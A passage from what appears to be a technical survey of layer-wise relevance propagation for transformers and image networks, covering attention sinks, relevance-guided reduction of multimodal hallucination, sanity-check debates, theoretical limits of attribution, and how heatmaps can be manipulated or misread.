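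Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure by clustering 23 graphs according to how relevance built up over the layers. They found three groups, one with only three members, but these did not match the groups they got when they sorted the graphs by the sources of relevance. SpRAy had revealed distinct strategies among image heatmaps, but clustering this much smaller set of graphs did not reveal any.

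### The attention sink

The heatmaps in this study leave out the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, and other special tokens because they would often dominate the picture. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for tokens that receive a lot of attention despite having little meaning. They traced the effect to softmax, which forces attention weights to add up to one. Even when no token is useful to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are the only ones visible from almost every position.

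Their experiments show that the content of these tokens hardly matters. They ran Llama 2 13B on a long book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when they replaced those four with line breaks.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token in a typical prompt. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, which acts as an "attention sink". The first token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added almost nothing to the residual stream. They argue that large models need heads to have this option because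 repeated averaging would otherwise make the vectors of different tokens too similar. The first token is usually a beginning-of-sequence marker, and both the marker and its position contribute to the sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), the marker still attracted attention after it was moved to the sixteenth position, and so did whichever token came first.

AttnLRP can still give a token that adds so little a large relevance score through its key. For example, a head might have attention logits of 3 for the first token and 0 for a later one, with values of 0.1 and 5. The first token gets 95% of the attention but supplies only 0.10 of the output of 0.33. If the head's relevance equals its output, CP-LRP gives the first token 0.10. AttnLRP gives 0.05 to its value and −0.17 to its key, because attention to the first token reduced how much of the later token the head copied. These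 scores can add up over hundreds of heads.

Relevance assigned to the first token cannot point to anything in the prompt. In a text generator, the first token attends only to itself, so its vectors are the same in every prompt that begins with it. Attention sinks at later positions can carry more information about the prompt. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks in models for images and text hold information about the whole input.

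Leaving out the special tokens makes the other words visible, but it also hides how much the special tokens contributed to the logit difference. Tan and colleagues scale the colors to the largest relevance among the remaining tokens, so even the most intensely colored word may have contributed only a small part of the difference.

The first token remains in the attribution graphs. In the graph for one MATH error, most of the relevance came from this token and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. The project page of Tan and colleagues gives the attention sink as an example of an internal bias that can override context. The paper also suggests that larger models depend less on the sink. In its example, the magnitude of the first token's average contribution falls from 0.145 in the 0.6B model to 0.041 in the 8B model. But the magnitude of the total relevance falls from 0.693 to 0.036,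 so the first token's contribution grows relative to the total.

### Changes with model size and training

To see how larger models avoid these errors, Tan and colleagues took the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B and explained the same token pairs in the 1.7B and 4B models. Most of the logit differences became negative, meaning the larger models gave the right token the higher logit. They then summed the relevance over three parts of the text: the instruction that sets the rule, the rest of the request, and the answer so far. The instruction's relevance was not negative in the 0.6B model but was clearly negative in the larger ones. Where the larger models still made the error, the relevance of all three parts was nearly the same at every size.

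Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But part of the shift follows from the method. The relevance scores should roughly add up to the logit difference, so correcting an error will usually make their total more negative, wherever the correction comes from. Only how that total is divided among the parts of the text provides additional evidence. The negative relevance of the instruction is therefore the most informative result, since it could have stayed at zero while the other parts changed.

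The selection of cases also favors the larger models, because the 0.6B model fails on all of them and almost any other model would get some right. A fairer comparison would include cases that the 0.6B model gets right and a larger one gets wrong.

The same caution applies to their study of training, which used saved versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think. They collected failures from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and explained the same token pairs in later versions. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and dropped again between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both changes came mainly from the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's relevance fell more steadily. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then made the relevance of all three parts more negative, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.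 Because the team chose cases that the model got wrong at step 1,000, some of the large improvement right after that step was to be expected.

### Steering generation toward the image

Relevance can also guide a model while it generates an answer. Models that take images or audio often hallucinate, for example by describing a chair that is not in the picture. In May 2026, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* introduced LIME (not the older explanation method of that name), which tries to prevent this by making each word depend more on the image or sound.

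LIME first measures how much of the next token's relevance goes to the image or audio tokens and how much goes to text, including the words generated so far. In tests on questions about objects and sounds, the image received only 10% of the relevance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the sound received 34% in Qwen2-Audio-7B.

The method then adds small adjustments to the keys and values in every layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Before each token, it improves these adjustments over several gradient steps, usually seven, and discards them once the token is chosen. The steps minimize

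loss = −average over image tokens of log(s_i) + λ · KL

where s_i is token i's share after a softmax over all the relevance scores. KL measures how far the adjusted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly to penalize this.

Suppose two image tokens have relevances of 0.1 each and a text token has 0.3. At the researchers' temperature of 0.1, the shares are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the first term is 2.24. If the relevances change to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the image tokens get shares of 0.42 each and the term falls to 0.86. This term favors spreading relevance evenly over the image, since it contains no information about where the object is. In practice, relevance also became more concentrated on the queried object, and the share of image relevance inside its outline rose from 27% to 35%. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty and the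 model's existing sensitivities, which make some changes in relevance much easier than others.

The gains were large for older models. On POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in a picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, accuracy rose only from 85.3% to 86.4%. On questions about sounds, Qwen2-Audio-7B improved from 56.2% to 63.4% in the easiest of three settings.

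In longer image descriptions by LLaVA, the sentence-level hallucination rate fell from 52% to 42.7%. The descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image (72.0%, down from 75.2%), so part of the improvement may come from their mentioning less overall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also hallucinated less, but without mentioning fewer of the objects present.

To test whether the direction of the change matters, the researchers kept the procedure the same but changed which tokens gained or lost relevance. The test used POPE questions about objects that were present:

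| Change in relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.2% |
| More for random tokens | 83.4% |
| More for the image | 90.4% |
| More for the object's region | 92.1% |
| Less for the image | 82.7% |
| Less for the object's region | 79.8% |

The random condition is a good control because it shows that adjusting the keys and values does not help by itself. But the right answer to all these questions was "yes", so a method that just made "yes" more likely would also raise the score. The improvement on the full benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects, makes this less of a concern for LIME.

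The researchers also found that the image's share of relevance rose by 0.12 where LIME corrected an answer but by only 0.03 where the answer stayed wrong. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they explained whichever answer the model gave, and so in the corrected cases they compared relevance for "no" with relevance for "yes". The image may simply receive more relevance when the model detects an object than when it misses one.

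LIME directly optimizes image relevance, so the rise in image relevance is not independent evidence that the model uses the image more. The researchers argue that LRP conserves relevance, so LIME can only redistribute it. But AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance, because softmax and biases can absorb some of it. A better check would be to hide the object and see whether the answer changes more with LIME than without it.

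LIME is slow and uses a lot of memory because each step needs derivatives of the relevance scores, which themselves depend on gradients. With seven steps, LLaVA generated 0.32 tokens per second instead of 3.02, and peak memory rose from 26 to 35 gigabytes. With five steps, it was still 6.7 times slower than normal and reached 88.8% on the easiest POPE questions. A competing method, MemVR, reached 88.5% and slowed the model by only 4%.

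Reducing the influence of text may also have drawbacks. *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* combines attention weights with their gradients and finds that hallucinations occur when the words generated so far have little influence on the next one. LIME counts those words as text and reduces their share of the relevance. The two studies measure influence differently, so their results need not conflict. A method that separated the question from the generated words could test whether to reduce the influence of both.

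## What the decomposition cannot guarantee

A relevance score depends on the model's output for one input, the propagation rules, and how the model's calculation is arranged. Perturbation tests show that the resulting heatmaps are often useful. But someone with only one heatmap would want guarantees, such as that a feature with high relevance influenced the output, or that a model with a different last layer would have produced a different heatmap. LRP offers fewer such guarantees than its conservation of relevance may suggest.

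### One function, two explanations

Suppose a model computes y = x1x2x3 for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. AttnLRP gives each factor of a product half of its relevance. If the model multiplies x1 by x2 first, the last multiplication gives 12 to x3 and 12 to the intermediate product, which passes 6 each to x1 and x2. If the model multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets the 12 instead:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
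|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computed as (x1x2)x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computed as x1(x2x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out score | 24 | 24 | 24 |

You, Zeng and colleagues use this example in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* to prove that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues had already found a violation in 2017, using two networks that differed only in the arrangement of their ReLUs.

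Even without products, two networks that compute the same function can get different relevances. For non-negative inputs, a network with the hidden neurons h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2 and the output h1 − h2 computes x1. If both inputs are 1, the α1β0 rule sends all the relevance through h1, the only positive contribution, and each input gets 0.5. In a network that passes x1 directly to the output, x1 gets all the relevance. The basic rule gives 1 and 0 in both cases, because it equals gradient×input in ReLU networks and the gradient depends only on the function. The rules that smooth out the gradient's noise no longer guarantee that equivalent networks get the same relevances.

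You et al. measured the effect in a small attention model without softmax, where the order of the matrix multiplications does not affect the output. They built two versions with the same weights, one computing (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values. Both recognized handwritten digits with 85% accuracy, but AttnLRP's heatmaps for the two versions had an average correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical heatmaps, as its definition guarantees, but their correlation with leave-one-out scores was −0.37, so implementation invariance does not make an explanation faithful.

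Standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. But adding the same vector to every key in these models can still change AttnLRP's scores without changing the output.

Researchers have a good reason not to demand implementation invariance for internal components, because they want LRP to explain a computation and not just a function. For example, a model that works out that Dallas is in Texas may give the same answer as a model that has memorized a link from Dallas to Austin, but researchers want the scores of their neurons to differ. This is a weak defense of the input scores in the table, because people rarely use a heatmap to learn the order in which the software multiplied numbers.

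You et al. suggest merging operations before propagating relevance. Developers already fold batch normalization, a step in many image networks that rescales activations by fixed amounts, into the layer before it. If AttnLRP treated x1x2x3 as one product, its rule for N factors would give each input a relevance of 8, whatever the grouping. The equivalent for a transformer would be a single rule for a whole attention block, which You et al. have not derived.

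### Removing one token as a standard

You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT, using two sets of film reviews. SST consists of single sentences and IMDB of whole reviews. To get leave-one-out scores, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. The table gives each method's average correlation with these scores, and its result in the perturbation test, measured as the gap between removing the least and the most relevant tokens first:

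| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with the leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP did, and on IMDB the two methods did about equally well. But in the perturbation test, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP was ahead on IMDB.

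You et al. conclude that passing relevance through softmax is a major source of error. Their comparison can't fully isolate the effect of softmax, because CP-LRP also gives the values all of a head's relevance instead of half. They also tried CP-LRP's treatment in only some layers. On SST, using it in the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the result for all twelve. On IMDB, using it in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, but using it in the first seven raised it to 0.30. These results don't support a general rule for choosing which layers to treat this way.

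There is also reason to doubt leave-one-out scores as a standard. They did worse in the perturbation test than both versions of LRP, and on IMDB their gap was less than half as large. A method that reproduced them perfectly would therefore also have done worse than LRP in that test. Part of the difference on IMDB may arise because the procedure scored tokens one at a time but removed them in groups of 16. The more basic problem is that leave-one-out scores miss redundant words, just as occlusion misses redundant patches.

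Leave-one-out scores also need not add up to the output. In the example above they add up to 72, three times the output, so no method that conserves relevance could match them exactly. Each score measures how the output changes when one token alone is removed. Low agreement with these scores shows that LRP measures something else, and deleting the token is the better way to measure the effect of a single deletion.

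### Heatmaps that ignore the later layers

A more serious criticism is that some LRP heatmaps hardly depend on the part of the network that makes the decision. The test for this comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels with those from normally trained networks.

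The plain gradient changed clearly in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the weights had been randomized. Gradient×input was in between. With most of a network's upper layers randomized, its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores were unrelated to the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model, also produces convincing outlines.

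In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied the test to several LRP rules and found that some failed it. They explained that α1β0 fails because each layer's backward pass multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices almost always approaches rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the pattern in the heatmap no longer depends on the relevances from later layers.

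A network with two neurons per layer is enough to see this happen. Suppose each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. Compare an explanation that starts with all the relevance on the left neuron with one that starts with all of it on the right:

| Layers passed | Started on the left | Started on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
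| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.5002, 0.4998 | 0.4998, 0.5002 |

After five layers the two explanations are practically the same. If each neuron instead passes down 150% and −50%, which also adds up to 100%, the difference between the explanations doubles at every layer. Negative contributions thus preserve information about what is being explained, but they also amplify noise. The smoothing that makes α1β0 heatmaps clean also removes information about the class.

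In VGG-16, the α1β0 rule gave nearly identical heatmaps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. Even in a six-layer network, random relevance vectors fed in at the top came out almost perfectly aligned at the bottom.

The proof covers α1β0 and the other rules of deep Taylor decomposition that allow no negative shares. In experiments, α2β1 also converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, the convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50, and the heatmaps were noisy. The basic rule did not converge. Sixt and colleagues also tested the common practice of using the basic rule near the output and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. This partly helped in VGG-16, where changing the class could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap but could not change the detail within them. In ResNet-50 the problem remained. Subtracting the heatmaps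 of two classes makes their differences visible but does not stop the convergence in the lower layers.

All these tests used convolutional image networks. In language models, AttnLRP uses the ε-rule throughout. This rule keeps negative contributions, so the proof does not apply there. In image transformers, AttnLRP uses the γ-rule, which keeps some negative contributions but approaches α1β0 as γ grows. Anyone who tunes γ to get cleaner heatmaps should therefore check that the heatmaps still differ between classes.

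Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give an example of heatmaps that did well on a benchmark without depending on the answer they were supposed to explain. Arras, Osman and Samek had created a benchmark of questions about scenes with simple geometric objects, and α1β0 heatmaps had located the relevant object very well. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which reached 93.5% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Those for a wrong answer, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", looked the same as those for the right one. The heatmaps did change with the question, because the network combines the question with the image features before its last layers. The relevant object stood out because the question mentioned it.

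Developers often adapt foundation models by training only the final layers. Sixt and Landgraf note that an α1β0 heatmap would not change when those layers are fine-tuned for a new task, so it could not explain the new model.

### The reply to the randomization tests

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, defend methods that score badly in these tests. They start from a contradiction between two kinds of evaluation. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did poorly under randomization, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients when the team blurred the most relevant parts of photographs.

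The randomization test favors noisy heatmaps. It usually compares heatmaps by structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, and a low value counts as success. Heatmaps made of random numbers get very low values, so a noisy method looks sensitive to the model even if it only produces different noise each time.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly intact when the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers are unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it either, and the lake should stay irrelevant. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence under random weights. By the team's formula, if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of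 contributing more to a randomly weighted neuron. In networks with residual connections, much of the signal bypasses the randomized layer. When the team randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the original ones and the LRP heatmap barely changed, as it should.

They conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap responds to the weights at all, but can't rank methods that do respond. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one of them determined the label.

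This is a convincing case against ranking methods by randomization, but there is also evidence against α1β0 that doesn't depend on randomization. In one trained network, its heatmaps were almost the same for different classes. Shared lower layers would explain some similarity between the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog", but not heatmaps as close to identical as those Sixt and colleagues measured.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer an explanation that accounts for both sides' observations. They show that α1β0, guided backpropagation and similar methods all discard negative terms in the backward pass, which pulls the result toward the input. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough neurons, the heatmap approximately copies the image. They therefore interpret such a heatmap as the input information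 that reaches the decision, not as a score for each pixel. That would explain why the heatmap looks sensible, does well in tests that remove the parts of the image it marks as brightest, and changes little when the weights change. It would also make the heatmap a poor guide to which of two classes a region supports.

### The gap in the Taylor derivation

Researchers have often cited deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules from a choice of reference points, as the theoretical foundation of LRP. Sixt and Landgraf examined this theory and found that it guarantees very little.

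A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, and its slope can change abruptly from one region to the next. A first-order expansion is exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. Expanding layer by layer, as deep Taylor decomposition does, cannot enlarge these regions, and the usual rules calculate reference points without ensuring that they lie in the input's region. Sixt and Landgraf tested 1,000 inputs on an untrained three-layer network. Every rule they tried produced some reference points outside the input's region, and for the γ-rule, only 39% of the points had the same gradient as the input.

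The choice of reference points is another difficulty. If they stay fixed while the input moves within a region, the procedure reduces to multiplying the gradient by the difference between the input and the reference point. With a reference point of zero, this is gradient×input, the method that deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. If the reference points move with the input, their movement affects the explanation, and the theory hardly restricts how they move.

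Consider a neuron with activation a that passes straight to the output. With a reference point ã, its relevance is a − ã. To expand this relevance again in the layer below, we need its slope with respect to a:

| Reference point ã | Relevance of the neuron | Slope used in the layer below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 1 |
| a/2 | a/2 | 0.5 |
| a − 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3a | −2a | −2 |

For an activation above 1, the last three reference points lie in the same linear region as a, yet the layer below gets a positive, zero or negative explanation depending on which one we pick. Montavon and colleagues recommend points where the relevance is zero, which would exclude these three. But a neuron with many inputs has infinitely many such points, so the explanation can still depend on which one we pick. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify virtually any explanation.

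Forbidding positive biases, as Montavon and colleagues did, does not guarantee a suitable reference point. A neuron with a bias of −1 outputs zero when all its inputs are zero, but its slope there is also zero, so an expansion around that point assigns no relevance. Smooth activation functions would remove the sharp boundaries between regions, but every layer would add another order of derivatives to the calculation.

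The critique removes a theoretical guarantee but does not affect the experimental evidence. The γ-rule did well in perturbation tests on image transformers, and that result doesn't depend on how the rule was derived. But a user can no longer argue that a heatmap is trustworthy because the rule has a mathematical derivation. The same applies to AttnLRP, which uses the Taylor argument for single operations and also requires a choice of reference points.

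### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some researchers have tried to show that no attribution method can do what users expect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether its output would rise if a feature increased a little. Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties:

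- A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline.
- A linear method, when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. If the model could be any function in a sufficiently rich class, then in the worst case no test based on such a score can answer the question better than random guessing.

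An example with one feature shows why. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, a complete method must give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0). That score is 1 if f rises steadily from 0 to 1. It is also 1 if f climbs from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1, even though increasing the feature further would lower the output. The score depends only on the values of f at the two end points, so it doesn't determine the slope at the input.

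Such failures can be common. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in nearly all cases. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

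LRP does not fit the theorem's definitions. Under them, a score depends only on the model's function, the input and the baseline, whereas LRP has no baseline and its scores also depend on the network's internal structure. LRP is designed to make its scores add up to the output itself. In a ReLU network without biases, an input of zero gives an output of zero, so the basic rule is complete relative to that baseline. But doubling every input to such a network doubles the output, so its function can't change slope in the way the proof requires. With biases, the basic rule's score for a feature still equals gradient×input. Dividing that score by the feature's value gives the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for sufficiently small changes.

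The smoothing rules have no such protection. For the inputs 1 and 2, the two-input network from earlier in this article outputs 6, and α1β0 gives the inputs scores of 2 and 4. The function 2x1 + 2x2 has the same output and scores. However, a small increase in x1 raises that function's output by twice as much, while the network's output stays the same. Functions with identical heatmaps can therefore respond differently to input changes. This is the substance of the theorem, although its formal statement does not cover LRP.

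*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rely on different features, and then no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This holds for any attribution method, including LRP. A heatmap of one particular model can still be correct, but a ranking from one training run may not describe the task. This is a good reason to repeat the training, as the study of EEG models did.

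Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For a ten-pixel watermark and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence on the watermark with over 90% probability and without false alarms. That takes far more computation than one backward pass, but it is unnecessary if a heatmap has already shown a researcher where to look, since the researcher can then test a few specific changes.

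### Interactions that single scores hide

A heatmap has one number per feature, so it can't show which features worked together. When two inputs are both 1, the product x1x2 and the average (x1 + x2)/2 both equal 1, and AttnLRP gives each input 0.5 for either function. Setting one input to 0 lowers the product to 0 but the average only to 0.5. Similarly, if a review calls a film "not good", the separate scores for "not" and "good" don't show the words' joint meaning.

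*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can succeed. Someone still has to find the right groups. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so scoring every group soon becomes impractical as group size grows. Scoring pairs remains practical in BiLRP because a dot product is already a sum of pairwise products.

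### Manipulated explanations

*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) drew attention to deliberate manipulation, in which an attacker obtains almost any heatmap while hardly changing the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* counts this among the well-documented failures of attribution. When a neuron switches off, the basic rule's scores jump but the output barely changes, and an attacker can exploit this.

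The supplier of a model could also manipulate the explanation by rewriting the network. For example, the supplier could change the hidden neurons of the earlier network, which computes x1 in a roundabout way, to h1 = x1 + 99x2 and h2 = 99x2. The output h1 − h2 is still x1, but if both inputs are 1, α1β0 now gives 99% of the relevance to x2, which has no influence on the output. If x1 were a person's sex and x2 their income, an auditor who trusted the heatmap would approve a model that decides by sex alone. The basic rule still gives x2 zero relevance here, and an auditor who changed x2 would see that the output stays the same.

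Other methods have similar weaknesses. Sixt and colleagues cite one study showing that slight changes to a model's architecture can produce arbitrary Grad-CAM heatmaps, and another in which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the bias of a classifier built to be biased. Methods that only query the model are therefore not necessarily safer, because a model can behave differently on the unnatural inputs they generate.

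### From a heatmap to a strategy

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where in the input the evidence lay. A person has to infer what the evidence was, and therefore which prediction strategy the model used. Relevance on the lower edge of a horse photograph could mean that the model responds to lettering, to a dark strip or to the texture of grass. That the model recognized horses by the source tag was a hypothesis until Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the photographs.

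*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a related distinction between an attribution, which divides up one output relative to some reference, and a causal effect, which is the result of intervening on a feature. Attributions support conclusions about causal effects only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. The relevance may have gone to a bias or to the softmax, or positive and negative contributions may have cancelled. The cause of a prediction may also lie in the calculation rather than in any part of the input, as with the arithmetic errors that no word of the prompt explained. A heatmap that shows nothing suspicious therefore doesn't prove that a model has no Clever Hans strategy.

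Interventions are most useful when rival hypotheses predict different results. Such tests have yet to be done for the marks on the COVID-19 scans. If the classifier relies on the lettering, replacing the marks on a GitHub scan with those typical of the NIH should make it less likely to predict COVID-19, and moving the marks to another corner should make little difference. If it relies on bright pixels in one corner, a blank white patch there should have the same effect as letters, and moving the marks should change the prediction substantially. If it identifies the source by the image's overall contrast, none of these edits should have much effect.

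Such experiments establish what a model uses, but deciding whether it should use it requires evidence from outside the model. Innani and colleagues mention a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered AI tools for predicting cancer patients' outcomes. The panel classed performance and generalizability as essential and explainability only as recommended. A hospital still has to test a COVID-19 classifier on its own patients' scans to know whether it works for them, even if the heatmaps look convincing.
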